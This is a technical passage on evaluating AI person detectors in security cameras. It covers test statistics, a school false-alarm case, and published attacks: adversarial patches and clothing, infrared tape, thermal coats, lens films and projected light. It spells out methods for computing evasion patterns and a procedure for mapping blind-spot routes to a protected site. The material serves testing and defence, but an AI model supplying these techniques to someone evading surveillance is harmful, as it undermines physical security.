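The researchers then used public footage of Shibuya Crossing, Broadway and Castro Street. For each of five detectors, they made a heatmap of average confidence and computed a path through the places where it was lowest. Compared with direct and random paths, this lowered the highest score along the way by 0.06 to 0.09, depending on the detector, and the average score by 0.04 to 0.13. These reductions are small, since someone whose score would have peaked at 0.95 still reaches about 0.86, which is enough for an alarm at many sites. Confidence may also be low in some places only because pedestrians there tend to hide one another. Blind spots alone will rarely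 defeat a well-placed camera, but where the score is already low, an adversarial pattern doesn't need to lower it as much.

As a countermeasure, Shams and colleagues let the confidence threshold vary with location. For Faster R-CNN, this eliminated the path's advantage in peak confidence and reduced its advantage in average confidence from 0.13 to 0.08. Lowering the threshold in a weak area can also let through more false detections there, so a vendor who adopts the countermeasure has to measure false alarms again.

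A site can make its own map in a day and a night:

1. Divide the visible ground into squares of about two metres and mark them on a still image from the camera.
2. Have several people cross each square in different directions, upright and crouching, by day and after dark.
3. For each square, note the share of analysed frames with a box above the confidence threshold, and the median score. Count a frame without a box as zero.
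4. Look for a chain of weak squares that leads from the fence to whatever the site protects.
5. Walk that chain repeatedly and record whether an alarm reaches the guard.

The highest score on a route can matter more than the average. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and a route crosses three squares with typical scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. Its average is 0.70, but the first square gives the intruder away. A route with three scores of 0.75 has a higher average and no detection at all. (A tracker that demands several good frames changes this calculation, which is why the last step uses real alarms.)

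### What a number of walks proves

The calculation behind the 59 walks in the warehouse example works for any number. After n independent walks without a miss, the highest miss rate m that is still possible at 95% confidence is:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 60 walks, m is 4.9%. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of walks.

| Walks without a miss | Miss rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
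| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Even a few misses weaken the claim. With one miss in 60 walks, the true miss rate could be as high as 7.7%. With three misses, the observed rate is 5%, but the true rate could be as high as 12.4%.

The first row of the table matters most for baseline testing. A vendor who spreads 60 walks evenly over twelve conditions has only five in the rain, and a camera that detects all five could still miss almost half of all intruders in the rain. Together, the 60 walks support a claim only about that mixture of conditions. A buyer who cares about rainy nights needs about 60 walks in those conditions, preferably spread over more than one night.

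The walks also have to be independent, and repeated walks by the same person on the same route are not. Suppose six people each walk ten times, and the system either always detects a given person or never does. The test then has only six independent results, and even a perfect score allows a miss rate of up to 39%. Real walks fall somewhere between this extreme and full independence. The effective number of walks can be estimated as n ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of walks, k is the number per person, and ρ measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 to 1. With a ρ of 0.2, the 60 walks are equivalent to about 21 independent ones, and a perfect score allows a miss rate of up to 13%. Having twenty people walk three times each would make a much better test.

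### Counting false alarms

Measuring false alarms requires hours of ordinary recording rather than test walks, and most trials will produce at least a few. If twelve cameras run for two weeks and raise ten false alarms, the observed rate is 10 ÷ 168 camera-days, or about 0.06 per camera per day. If false alarms occur independently, the true rate could be as high as 0.10 at 95% confidence, which is about 1.2 false alarms a day for the site.

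False alarms often come in clusters. A spider on one lens can cause fifty in a night, and a trial over two dry weeks in June is a poor guide to how many the first autumn storm will cause. The i-LIDS list of distractions is a useful check on whether a trial was varied enough. It includes animals, flickering light, shadows through the fence and the moment when a camera switches from colour to monochrome.

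A false-alarm rate measured at the software's output also leaves out what people do with the alarm. On 20 October 2025, police in Baltimore County, Maryland, handcuffed a 16-year-old at gunpoint outside Kenwood High School. He had been eating crisps, but the police were responding to an alert from Omnilert, a system that searches school camera images for guns.

The software made the first error when it mistook a bag of chips for a gun. Omnilert blamed the lighting, the packet's colouring and the way he held it, according to The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*. The Baltimore Banner later reported that Maryland's Inspector General for Education had concluded that the position and angle of his hand triggered the alert. In their legal complaint, the students put the software's confidence at 90%, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of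 Doritos as Gun* (2026).

Omnilert's monitoring team then reviewed the image, thought it resembled a gun and forwarded it, and the alert went out at 7:04 p.m. The school district's safety staff also reviewed the image, reached the opposite conclusion and cancelled the alert at 7:05 or 7:06. Under the procedure that Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) described, the cancellation should have ended the matter, because other administrators receive alerts only for their information.

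But the school's principal had opened the alert on her phone and enlarged the picture. She told investigators she noticed the cancellation only later. At 7:17 she reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct, and police arrived at 7:23. The students sued in November 2026. Their complaint accuses the principal of overriding the cancellation, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*. The district has said she didn't know about it. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* later placed the cancellation after the police search, but the district's timeline and the inspector general's findings contradict this.

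The system's error rate is less clear. The Banner reported that the inspector general found fewer than 1% of alerts required a call to the police. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* describes this as 99% false positives, which may overstate the errors, since correctly detecting a police officer's own pistol would not require a call either. The students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News that the county gets 12 false positives a day. Across the 9,500 cameras in the inspector general's report, that would be about one per camera every two years. A vendor could present that rate as excellent, but staff would still have to respond to a possible gunman 12 times a day.

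Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that its system sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people, because missing a real gun would be the worst outcome. This choice is defensible, but it makes those people part of the detector, so they need testing too. Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, ten of them in the police department. If each independently has a 1% chance of overlooking a cancellation and acting on the original alert, there is a 14% chance that at least one will. A buyer can measure this with a drill, agreed with the police beforehand, in which the safety team sends a staged alert, cancels it after a minute and counts how many people still act on it.

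## How printed patterns hide people from a detector

An attacker computes an adversarial pattern in much the same way that a vendor trains a detector, except that he leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pattern until the boxes disappear. He needs pictures of people, a detector whose weights he has, and a program that repeats four steps:

1. Paste the current pattern, which starts out as random colours, onto every person in a batch of pictures.
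2. Run the detector and note how high it scores each person.
3. Calculate for each pixel of the pattern which change of colour would lower those scores.
4. Make a small change in that direction and go on to the next batch.

Because the pictures show many different people, the finished pattern doesn't depend on one person's build or clothes. It still depends on the detector used to make it, and the third step requires that detector's weights. To attack a closed commercial product, the attacker usually has to make the pattern with another detector and rely on it transferring to the target.

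### The 2019 Leuven patch

Early attacks on object detectors mostly targeted stop signs, which all look alike. At KU Leuven in Belgium, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, applied the method to people, who vary far more. They computed a square patch, about 40 cm wide, for someone to hold in front of his body on a piece of cardboard. Their target was the detector YOLOv2, and the program adjusted the patch to make this loss as small as possible:

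L = L_obj + α × L_nps + β × L_tv

- L_obj is the highest object score in the picture. If the highest score falls below the confidence threshold, all the others do too.
- L_nps, the non-printability score, measures how far the patch's colours are from those a printer can produce. The program takes each pixel's distance to the nearest printable colour and adds these distances up.
- L_tv, the total variation, measures how abruptly the colours change. For a pixel p with neighbours q and r, it is √((p − q)² + (p − r)²), summed over the patch. A pixel with a value of 0.5 adds nothing if both neighbours are also 0.5, but adds 0.5 if they are 0.8 and 0.9. This term keeps the patch from turning into fine speckle.

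The factors α and β determine how much printability and smoothness count relative to hiding the person. The researchers set them by experiment.

YOLOv2 gives each box an object score, which estimates how likely the box is to contain an object, and a class score for each type of object. The researchers computed one patch to lower the object score, one to lower the "person" score and one to lower the product of the two. They pasted each patch onto pedestrians in a public set of test pictures, with a patch of random colours as a control.

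| Patch on the person | Recall |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random colours | 87.1% |
| Computed to lower the "person" score | 77.6% |
| Computed to lower the product of both scores | 39.3% |
| Computed to lower the object score | 26.5% |

Lowering the "person" score tends to make the detector label the person as something else instead of removing the box. One of the patches that targeted both scores came to look like a teddy bear, and YOLOv2 classified it as one. Such a patch is less likely to work on a detector that has no class for teddy bears.

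The random patch hid 13% of people just by covering part of them. Compared with that control, the best computed patch lowered recall by about 70%. The 100% in the first row is true by definition, because the researchers used YOLOv2's own boxes as the correct answers, which left out anyone it normally misses. They also describe the results as the share of alarms a patch could prevent, although they scored single pictures rather than events.

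All of these results are digital. The researchers also filmed people holding the printed patch and judged that it worked quite well, but they gave no count. They name several limits. The patch has to be in the right place, because the program always pasted it at the centre of the person. The program also rotated it by no more than 20 degrees, and the researchers suggest adding further distortions. The patch transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design. Distance is another limit, since a 40 cm patch is only about 20 pixels wide on a person 86 pixels tall, the minimum height that Axis recommends.

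### Surviving movement, folds and print

A pattern computed for one exact arrangement of pixels can fail if the picture changes slightly. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, 2025) presents an attack that makes faint changes across the whole picture. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) tried it on the DETR detector in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, and mAP fell to 13%. Resizing the attacked pictures to their original dimensions alone brought it back up to 67%.

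The standard remedy is expectation over transformation. The attacker lowers the average score over many random versions of the picture, in which the pattern is larger, smaller, tilted, darker or noisier:

minimise over P: the average over t of score(picture with t(P))

Here P is the pattern and t is a random transformation. Suppose pattern A lowers the score to 0.1 when it faces the camera but leaves it at 0.9 when tilted, while pattern B lowers it to 0.4 in both cases. A averages 0.5 and B averages 0.4, so the program selects B, which keeps the score below a threshold of 0.5 in both views. Thys and colleagues already varied rotation, size, noise, brightness and contrast. Much of the later progress came from adding transformations that more closely match what happens between the printer and the detector.

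Thys and colleagues expected a good simulation of clothing to lead to a T-shirt that makes its wearer virtually invisible to such cameras. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested a version of this idea in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*. A patch computed with the Leuven method and printed on a shirt hid the moving wearer from YOLOv2 in only 18% of video frames, because folds distort a pattern in ways that rotation and scaling don't reproduce.

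To model the folds, Xu and colleagues printed a checkerboard on a T-shirt, filmed people moving in it and tracked the corners of the squares from frame to frame. They then fitted a thin plate spline, a formula for how far each point (x, y) of the shirt moves:

movement = a₀ + a₁x + a₂y + Σ cᵢ U(rᵢ), with U(r) = r² log r

The first three terms shift and stretch the shirt as a whole. The sum adds a bend around each tracked corner, where rᵢ is the distance to corner i. With the fitted numbers a and c, the program can wrinkle any candidate pattern the way the real cloth would. The researchers also compared 960 printed colours with their digital originals so the program could predict how printing changes a colour.

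The resulting shirt hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in 74% of frames in the digital test and 57% in the physical one. When the pattern was designed without modelling the shirt's folds, the figures were 48% and 37%. In the physical test, the shirt worked better indoors (64%) than outdoors (47%). It worked less well when the wearer sat down (32%), which hides part of the shirt. The shirt worked well up to about 4 metres from the camera and with the wearer turned up to about 20 degrees away from it. At 30 degrees the success rate dropped sharply, and beyond 7 metres the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly.

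If a pattern hides its wearer in 57% of frames, an alarm is still quite possible, because the detector would find the wearer in more than 20 of the 50 frames it analyses during a five-second walk.

### Unknown cameras

Differences in image processing between camera models affect a printed pattern more than they affect an ordinary person. Wei, Wang and colleagues showed this in *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection* (NeurIPS 2024) by photographing the same scene with six cameras. Detection scores for people without a patch hardly changed from camera to camera, while scores for people with a patch varied considerably.

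The researchers trained a network to imitate a camera's image processing, with six adjustable settings for colour, tone and noise reduction. Two programs then took turns of 20 steps each, one adjusting the patch to hide the person and the other adjusting the camera settings to make the person detectable again. This pushes the patch towards a design that works even under unfavourable settings.

In the physical test, one person carried the patch and another person without a patch served as the control. Each camera took 20 photographs, and the patch hid its carrier from the detector YOLOv5 in 90% to 100% of them, depending on the camera. The Leuven patch worked in 0% to 35%, and a patch of random colours never worked. The contest seems to have made the patch more effective, since a patch computed without any camera model worked in 70% of photographs overall, and one computed with random camera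 settings worked in 68%.

JPEG compression made almost no difference, and the patch still worked in 93% of photographs. But the researchers knew the detector's weights, so the attack was black-box only with respect to the camera. They also used two ordinary cameras and four phones, but no security cameras, and scored still photographs.

### Clothes that work from all sides

A patch on the chest stops working when its wearer turns away. Later designs cover whole garments, for example with a repeating texture, so that part of the pattern faces the camera from any direction. Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, tested such a texture from 2022 in simulated walking videos, where it hid the wearer from YOLOv3 in 81% of frames. When Wei and colleagues confined the same texture to a patch one fifth as tall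 as the person, it hid only 9% of people in a digital test, compared with 7% for random colours. The two tests used different detectors and thresholds, but the smaller area probably explains much of the gap.

These textures are conspicuous, and a guard or passer-by may remember them. Other researchers have tried designs that look like ordinary prints or camouflage, but these are much less effective. In the walking videos, two natural-looking designs each hid the wearer in about 41% of frames. In Wei and colleagues' digital test, the two natural-looking designs did no better than random colours. However, software defences have difficulty with natural-looking patches. The benchmark *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* attributes this to the patches' data distribution rather than to the fine detail that researchers commonly blame.

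Zhou and colleagues' own design is an outfit of shirt, trousers and hat, computed for a whole walk instead of for single frames. The program starts from photographs of real clothes, reduces them to six printable colours per garment, and simulates how the cloth moves on a walking person. It then renders the walk from many directions and minimises a weighted sum of the scores in all frames:

L_seq = Σ wₜ Lₜ, with wₜ = exp(γLₜ) ÷ Σ exp(γLₖ)

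Lₜ is the score in frame t, and γ, which the researchers set to 2, determines how much more weight the highest-scoring frames get. If a walk had two frames with scores of 0.8 and 0.2, their weights would be 0.77 and 0.23. The program therefore focuses on the frame where the detector is most likely to spot the wearer.

The outfit hid its wearer from YOLOv3 in 95% of simulated frames and, once the researchers had sewn and filmed it, in 86% of real ones. For an alarm, however, the share of whole videos without a detection matters more, and that was 74% in simulation and only 40% in reality. The share of frames can be misleading, since a version computed frame by frame hid the wearer in 71% of real frames but stayed undetected throughout in only 4% of videos. Removing the hat from the first version reduced the share of real videos with no detection from 40% to 12.5%.

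The published comparison doesn't include the same walks in ordinary clothes, so YOLOv3 may have missed some of these people even without the pattern. As the camera's elevation rose from 40 to 70 degrees, the success rate of the weakest rival design rose from 7% to 52% of frames. That design was hardly better suited to steep views, so YOLOv3 was probably missing many people seen from above, whatever they wore. At 40 degrees, such misses must have been rare, because the weakest design succeeded in only 7% of frames. Zhou and colleagues' outfit succeeded in 87% of simulated frames at that angle, so most of its effect there must come from the pattern. The simulated camera was always 4 metres away, which is close for a perimeter.

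| Pattern | Detector | Threshold | Digital success | Physical success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leuven patch | YOLOv2 | 0.4 | 74% of people (random colours: 13%) | No count |
| T-shirt with modelled folds | YOLOv2 | 0.7 | 74% of frames | 57% of frames |
| Patch with modelled camera | YOLOv5 | 0.001 digital, apparently 0.25 physical | 54% of people | 96% of photographs |
| Outfit for a whole walk | YOLOv3 | 0.3 | 95% of frames, 74% of videos | 86% of frames, 40% of videos |

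The thresholds differ too much to rank the attacks. The T-shirt only had to lower the score to 0.7, which is easier than lowering it to 0.3. In the digital test of the camera patch, a score as low as 0.001 still counted as a detection, which probably explains why the patch appears to work better in reality than on a computer.

### Transfer to a detector the attacker doesn't have

In the RAND experiment with tiny pictures, keeping the weights secret helped the defender only slightly. With patterns on clothing, the benefit of secrecy ranges from very large to very small. Xu and colleagues computed one T-shirt pattern to fool YOLOv2 and another to fool Faster R-CNN. In the digital test, each shirt hid its wearer from the detector it was made for in 61% to 74% of frames, but from the other detector in only 10% to 13%. They then computed a single pattern for both, giving more weight to whichever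 detector was harder to fool. It hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in 53% of frames and from Faster R-CNN in 47%. An attacker can therefore target more than one known detector with the same shirt, although this doesn't show how well the shirt would work against a third.

Zhou and colleagues got very different results. They computed their outfit's pattern using only YOLOv3, yet in simulation it hid the wearer from four other detectors in 85% to 95% of frames. The real clothes hid the wearer from the newer YOLOv8 in 84% of frames and from Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector, in 63%. Some of these may again be ordinary misses, which different detectors can share.

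Better methods probably explain some of the difference. *A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks* (2026) explains that varying the picture during the computation keeps an attack from fitting one model too closely, and Zhou and colleagues varied the walk, the cloth, the light and the camera. Similarity between the detectors matters as well. According to *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), attacks transfer between models with similar backbones, even if the models do different tasks. (The backbone is the part of the network that extracts features from the picture.)

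Bad conditions can add to the effect of a poorly matched patch. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) reports that patches not computed for detectors lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP from 36.9% to 33.6%. With image noise added, mAP fell to 20.9%, although noise alone would also lower it.

### The February 2026 benchmark

Studies of transfer are hard to compare because they use different pictures, detectors and definitions of success. Winter and colleagues therefore ran four attacks against seven detectors under the same conditions. All four attacks make small changes across the whole picture and add no patch. EBAD is designed to make the detector assign a wrong class, while OSFD distorts the features the network relies on without aiming for a particular error. The table shows how much of its mAP each detector lost when the researchers computed these two attacks with YOLOv3 as the target or substitute.

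| Detector | Type of backbone | mAP without attack | Loss to EBAD | Loss to OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | Convolutional | 75.8% | 75% | 91% |
| YOLOX | Convolutional | 87.5% | 12% | 84% |
| DETR | Convolutional | 80.3% | 54% | 90% |
| Mask R-CNN | Transformer | 86.9% | 17% | 86% |
| DINO | Transformer | 89.6% | 4.5% | 27% |

A convolutional network passes small filters over the picture, while a transformer uses a mechanism called attention to relate distant parts of it. Winter and colleagues conclude that current attacks transfer poorly to modern transformer-based detectors such as DINO.

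The figures show clear resistance in only one detector, DINO, which had a large transformer backbone and the best accuracy in the test. DETR, which is transformer-based apart from its backbone, lost 90% of its mAP to OSFD, and Mask R-CNN with a transformer backbone lost 86%. DINO's loss to OSFD rose from 27% to 40% when the researchers computed the attack on a substitute more like it, the Mask R-CNN with a transformer backbone.

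Six months later, *Corrupting Attention* (2026) described an attack computed directly on a transformer's attention. The attack makes detection fail and transfers between DETR and DINO. Both detectors had the same convolutional backbone in this test, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier result for DINO with a transformer backbone. But it suggests that some of DINO's apparent strength came from the lack of attacks designed for transformers.

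mAP can also fall without people disappearing from the detector's output. In Wei and colleagues' digital test, one patch reduced average precision to 21%, lower than their own patch did, mainly by making the detector draw extra boxes. In the physical test, that patch almost never hid anyone. For this reason, Winter and colleagues also measured the share of objects that a detector both finds and classifies correctly. The OSFD attack lowered this share by 70% for YOLOv3 and by 12% for DINO. Winter and colleagues did not test any attack designed to make objects vanish, because no recent one had public code.

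The researchers then tried adversarial training, which means training a detector further on attacked pictures with the correct labels. They compared several mixtures on YOLOv3.

| Extra training on | mAP, ordinary pictures | mAP under OSFD | mAP under strong EBAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures only | 75.8% | 8.3% | 28.1% |
| Strong EBAD only | 68.7% | 49.4% | 66.0% |
| OSFD only | 73.5% | 69.1% | 53.5% |
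| 75% OSFD, 25% strong EBAD | 73.0% | 68.9% | 64.8% |

The mixture protected against both attacks and lowered performance on ordinary pictures by less than three percentage points. Diluting attacked pictures with ordinary ones weakened the protection much more than it improved performance on ordinary pictures. When only a quarter of the pictures came from CAA, another of the four attacks, mAP under OSFD was 23%, compared with 53% when all of them did, and the gain on ordinary pictures was only about two points.

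These figures measure protection against known attacks, since the hardened detectors faced the same set of attacks as before. An adaptive attack on the new weights could do better. Wei and colleagues' experiment with printed patches has the same limitation. After adversarial training on their patch, its physical success rate fell from 96% to zero, and two close variants reached at most 4%, but they did not try a patch of an unrelated design.

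### Applying these results to an untested product

The February benchmark altered whole images digitally, which an intruder can't do, so DINO's resistance and YOLOv3's losses there don't show whether a printed shirt would hide someone from either detector. *PADetBench* (2024), which covers 23 physical attacks and 48 detectors, is closer to what a security camera would face, but it relies on simulation to keep the conditions equal.

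The label "transformer-based" on a data sheet is also weak evidence of safety. The buyer learns more by asking which backbone the detector uses and which public network its training started from. If the vendor made only modest changes to a published detector, the attacker's substitute can closely resemble the product.

A low average rate of transfer protects a product much less than it seems to, because an attacker who owns the same camera can try many patterns and keep the best. Suppose one pattern in ten works against the product. If the patterns succeed or fail independently, an attacker who tries ten has about a 65% chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65).

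The vendor has the weights, so it can compute a pattern on the product itself instead of relying on transfer. If a competent attempt to do this fails, that is better evidence that the detector resists such patterns than the failure of a borrowed pattern. A buyer without the weights can at least insist on recent patterns computed on several public detectors, including one with the product's type of backbone. The choice of pattern can decide the result. In Wei and colleagues' test with the iPhone, the 2019 Leuven patch failed in all 20 photographs and the newer patch succeeded in all 20.

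## Attacks on infrared and thermal cameras, lenses, trackers and vision-language models

The printed patterns described so far rely on colour, and at night many sites depend on infrared or thermal pictures in which printed colours can disappear. Other attacks leave the intruder's clothes alone and go through the lens, the lighting or the tracker. Dela Cruz and colleagues sort attacks on surveillance systems along four dimensions:

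- Persistence is how long the failure lasts, from a single frame to a whole track.
- Sensor is the type of camera the attack works on, such as visible-light, thermal or a pair of both.
- Carrier is the physical thing that puts the pattern in front of the camera, such as a print, a garment or a heating element.
- Objective is what the attacker achieves, such as hiding someone, creating false objects or swapping two identities.

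The Leuven patch is a piece of cardboard that hides a person from a visible-light camera, frame by frame. A test that uses only this patch provides little evidence of how a system would handle an attack that has a different goal, targets another type of camera, works across frames or uses something other than cardboard.

### What each sensor measures

A near-infrared camera records reflected light, as an ordinary camera does, but at wavelengths just beyond red. Many security cameras can record both visible and near-infrared light. By day, a filter blocks infrared light so that colours look right. In the dark, the camera disables the filter and switches on lamps around the lens that emit infrared light, which people can't see.

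Niu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Physics-Based Adversarial Attack on Near-Infrared Human Detector for Nighttime Surveillance Camera Systems*, give two reasons why colour prints fade in near-infrared images. The sensor's red, green and blue pixels respond almost equally to light of about 850 nanometres, the usual wavelength of the lamps, so the image turns grey. Dyed fabrics of any colour also reflect that light about equally well, so most clothes look plain and pale. If a vendor walks past a night camera in a colour-printed shirt and triggers an alarm, the test may therefore show little more than that the camera can detect someone in a white shirt. Inks differ, so the tester should look at the garment through the camera before counting the result.

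A thermal camera needs no lamp because it records the heat that objects give off. A printed shirt has much the same temperature all over, so the print hardly shows in the image. To attack a thermal camera, someone has to make parts of their clothing appear warmer or cooler.

### Reflective and dark tape at night

Niu and colleagues attacked a near-infrared detector with two kinds of tape. Retro-reflective tape sends light back towards its source, and because the camera's lamps sit next to its lens, the tape looks bright from almost any angle. Insulating tape reflects little infrared light and looks dark. The researchers divided a 3D model of a person into 31 parts and used a program to choose which should be bright and which dark. With the head, hands and feet fixed as dark, the other 26 parts allowed about 67 million combinations, so the program tested only some of them. It kept the patterns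 that lowered the detector's average score, recombined them and repeated the search.

This method needs the detector's scores but not its weights. An attacker who can only see whether a camera raises an alarm gets much less information from each attempt, and would probably run the search on a substitute detector first.

The researchers then photographed people in the real tape from all sides and ran the pictures through standard YOLOv5. As a control, some people wore reflective tape all over.

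| Distance | Detected in ordinary clothes | Hidden by all-reflective clothing | Hidden by the computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 100% | 33% | 76% |
| 4 m | 99% | 34% | 91% |
| 5 m | 96% | 28% | 96% |

On average, the computed pattern hid 88% of the people the detector would otherwise have found, compared with 32% for the control. It worked better at 5 metres than at 3, because at close range the dark tape no longer looks fully black and the head and hands are easier to see. Niu and colleagues infer that the attack suits the longer distances of real surveillance, but they did not test it beyond 5 metres, and the light from a camera's own lamps weakens with distance.

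The control result is concerning because reflective clothing is common on industrial sites. If full coverage hides about a third of people, a high-visibility vest might hide some too, so the baseline night walks should include someone wearing one.

Training a detector further on night footage may make it easier to fool. In simulation, the best pattern hid 56% of people from standard YOLOv5, and random patterns hid 13%. After the researchers trained the detector further on near-infrared pictures, those figures rose to 94% and 80%. They blame the lack of variety in such pictures, which teaches the detector to expect plain, pale clothes. However, their training set showed only 13 people, and a broader collection might have done less harm. Vendors can check for this effect by testing their detector with random tape patterns before and after any such training.

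The tape can look black to the eye, so a passer-by may notice nothing, but on the recording the wearer appears in glaring and dark patches. A guard who holds a torch near his eyes should also see the reflective parts light up.

### Patterns made of heat

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, hid 36 small insulating squares inside a coat that looks ordinary to the eye. Each square holds back body heat and appears as a dark patch in a thermal picture. (The paper became openly available in August 2026, but other researchers already cite it as a 2025 journal article.)

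To decide where the squares should go, the researchers covered 3D models of a person and a coat with real thermal photographs. A program rendered the figure from every direction and moved and turned the squares to make this loss as small as possible:

L = L_det + λ × L_dist

L_det is the highest object score of any box that sufficiently overlaps the figure. L_dist falls as the squares move apart, up to a limit, which keeps them from piling up. The factor λ sets the weight of L_dist. Without L_dist, the coat hid the simulated figure in 73% of pictures, compared with 86% when λ was 0.1.

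In the physical test, eight volunteers turned in place at 3, 5 or 7 metres from a thermal camera. The table gives the share of pictures in which the YOLOv9 detector missed them.

| Coat | Simulation | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Squares placed at random | 38% | 27% | 23% |
| Squares placed by the program | 86% | 80% | 77% |

The random coat contains the same material, so most of the effect comes from the arrangement. Using 60 squares worked slightly worse than using 36. The test produced 2,000 pictures for each type of coat, but they show only eight people turning on the spot, so they are far from independent. The confidence threshold was also fairly high, at 0.7.

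Several conditions weakened the attack. The coat worked in more than 78% of pictures taken from up to 8 metres away, but its success rate fell quickly beyond that. Crossing the arms in front of the chest reduced the rate from 81% to 61%. Above about 30°C, the squares are nearly as warm as the body and the pattern fades, so a vendor who tests only on summer afternoons will overestimate how well its camera resists the attack.

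How well the arrangement worked against other detectors depended on which detectors the researchers had used to compute it. A real coat with an arrangement computed on YOLOv9 alone hid its wearer from YOLOv8 in 50% of pictures and from the transformer-based DINO in 19%. When the researchers used three detectors together, these figures rose to 68% and 57%, although neither YOLOv8 nor DINO was among the three. The 19% may include many pictures in which DINO would have missed the wearer anyway, because the comparison includes no plain-coat result for DINO.

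### A garment for two sensors

Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) designed a T-shirt to attack systems that pair a visible-light camera with a thermal one. Their paper, *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*, was presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026. The shirt is plain black until the wearer switches on a heating layer. At about 30°C the black dye turns transparent and uncovers a colour pattern for the visible-light camera, while the shape of the heated area forms a second pattern for the thermal one. The change takes up to 50 seconds.

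In digital tests on four detectors, the visible pattern hid 38% to 54% of people, compared with 25% to 35% for the Leuven patch. The thermal pattern hid 80% to 89%, so the visible-light camera is the harder of the two to fool. How a site combines the two cameras also makes a large difference. Against YOLOv5, the visible pattern hid 50% of people and the thermal pattern hid 89%. If the two failures were independent, a system that raises an alarm when either camera finds a person would miss the wearer in 44% of cases (0.499 × 0.886), while a system that requires both cameras to agree would miss the wearer in 94%. These combined rates are only illustrative, because the visible and thermal figures come from different collections of pictures.

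There is less evidence from physical tests. Long and colleagues report a success rate above 80% in real surroundings, but they provide example pictures from rooms, a lift, a shopping centre and a street rather than a table of counts. In these pictures, the detectors find bystanders in ordinary clothes but miss the wearer at distances of up to 30 metres and within 35 degrees of the front. Farther away, the visible pattern is too small and blurred to work, but the thermal one still does.

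The 30-metre figure can't be compared directly with the 8 metres at which Zhu and colleagues' coat began to fail, because the two studies used different cameras. A person at 30 metres can look larger through a long lens than a person at 8 metres through a wide one, so a test report should state the person's height in pixels as well as the distance.

The wearer of a heat-activated garment can pass a gate guard in what looks like a black T-shirt and switch on the pattern afterwards, so the tester has to film the same walk with the garment cold, warming up and hot. The dye turns clear between 28 and 32°C, so strong sun might reveal the visible pattern without the heater. A search at the gate could find the heating pads and battery.

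None of these three infrared studies measured whether an alarm would have reached a guard. Dela Cruz and colleagues describe five successive stages of testing: digital pictures, a physical carrier at short range, changes of distance and camera, whole tracks, and several sensors with activation on demand. They find that most papers cover only the early stages. A vendor can use the published figures to choose which garments to test, but has to measure the event-level detection rate itself.

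### Films on the lens and light on the scene

An attacker who can reach the camera may not need special clothes at all. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, put a mostly translucent sticker on a lens and made image classifiers, which name the main object in a picture, give a chosen wrong answer 49.6% of the time. Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2020), in *The Translucent Patch*, extended the idea to detectors. Their film carries a few blurred, coloured spots, which mix with the scene behind them:

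recorded value = scene × (1 − α) + spot × α

Here α is the opacity of the spot at that pixel. If the scene has a brightness of 200, the spot 50, and α is 0.3, the camera records 155. The program chose the spots' positions, shapes and colours to hide every stop sign from YOLOv5 while leaving other objects detectable. According to the abstract, the printed film hid 42% of stop signs, and the detector still found nearly 80% of other objects. In the introduction, however, the same 42% is a fall in average precision, which is a different measure.

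Nobody in that study tried to hide people, but a film that suppressed only the "person" class would be a problem for a security camera. It would leave the boxes around cars in place, so an operator could conclude that the camera was working. Even a plain tint can interfere with detection. When Zolfi and colleagues put a red film over the front camera of a Tesla, the car failed to detect a stop sign.

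The film's spots also stay in the same place in every picture, even when the scene is empty. Comparing the current view with one from the day of installation should therefore reveal them, unless a supplier fitted the film before delivery. Some designs are harder to recognise as tampering. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), a survey, mentions stickers that imitate raindrops, as well as colour films placed between lens and object that work by day and night.

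An attacker can project light without touching the camera or the target. The attack needs only a cheap projector, a camera and a computer, and the pattern can be switched on for just a moment, according to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022). But people nearby can also see the light.

In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, presented at the NDSS security symposium in 2026, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) shone an infrared lamp through a printed film onto traffic signs. The equipment cost less than $50. In one physical test, all ten of their patterns hid a sign from a detector 7 metres away. With ten attempts, the true success rate could be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. In tests from a car moving at up to 30 km/h, patterns meant to hide a sign did so in 80% to 86% of frames.

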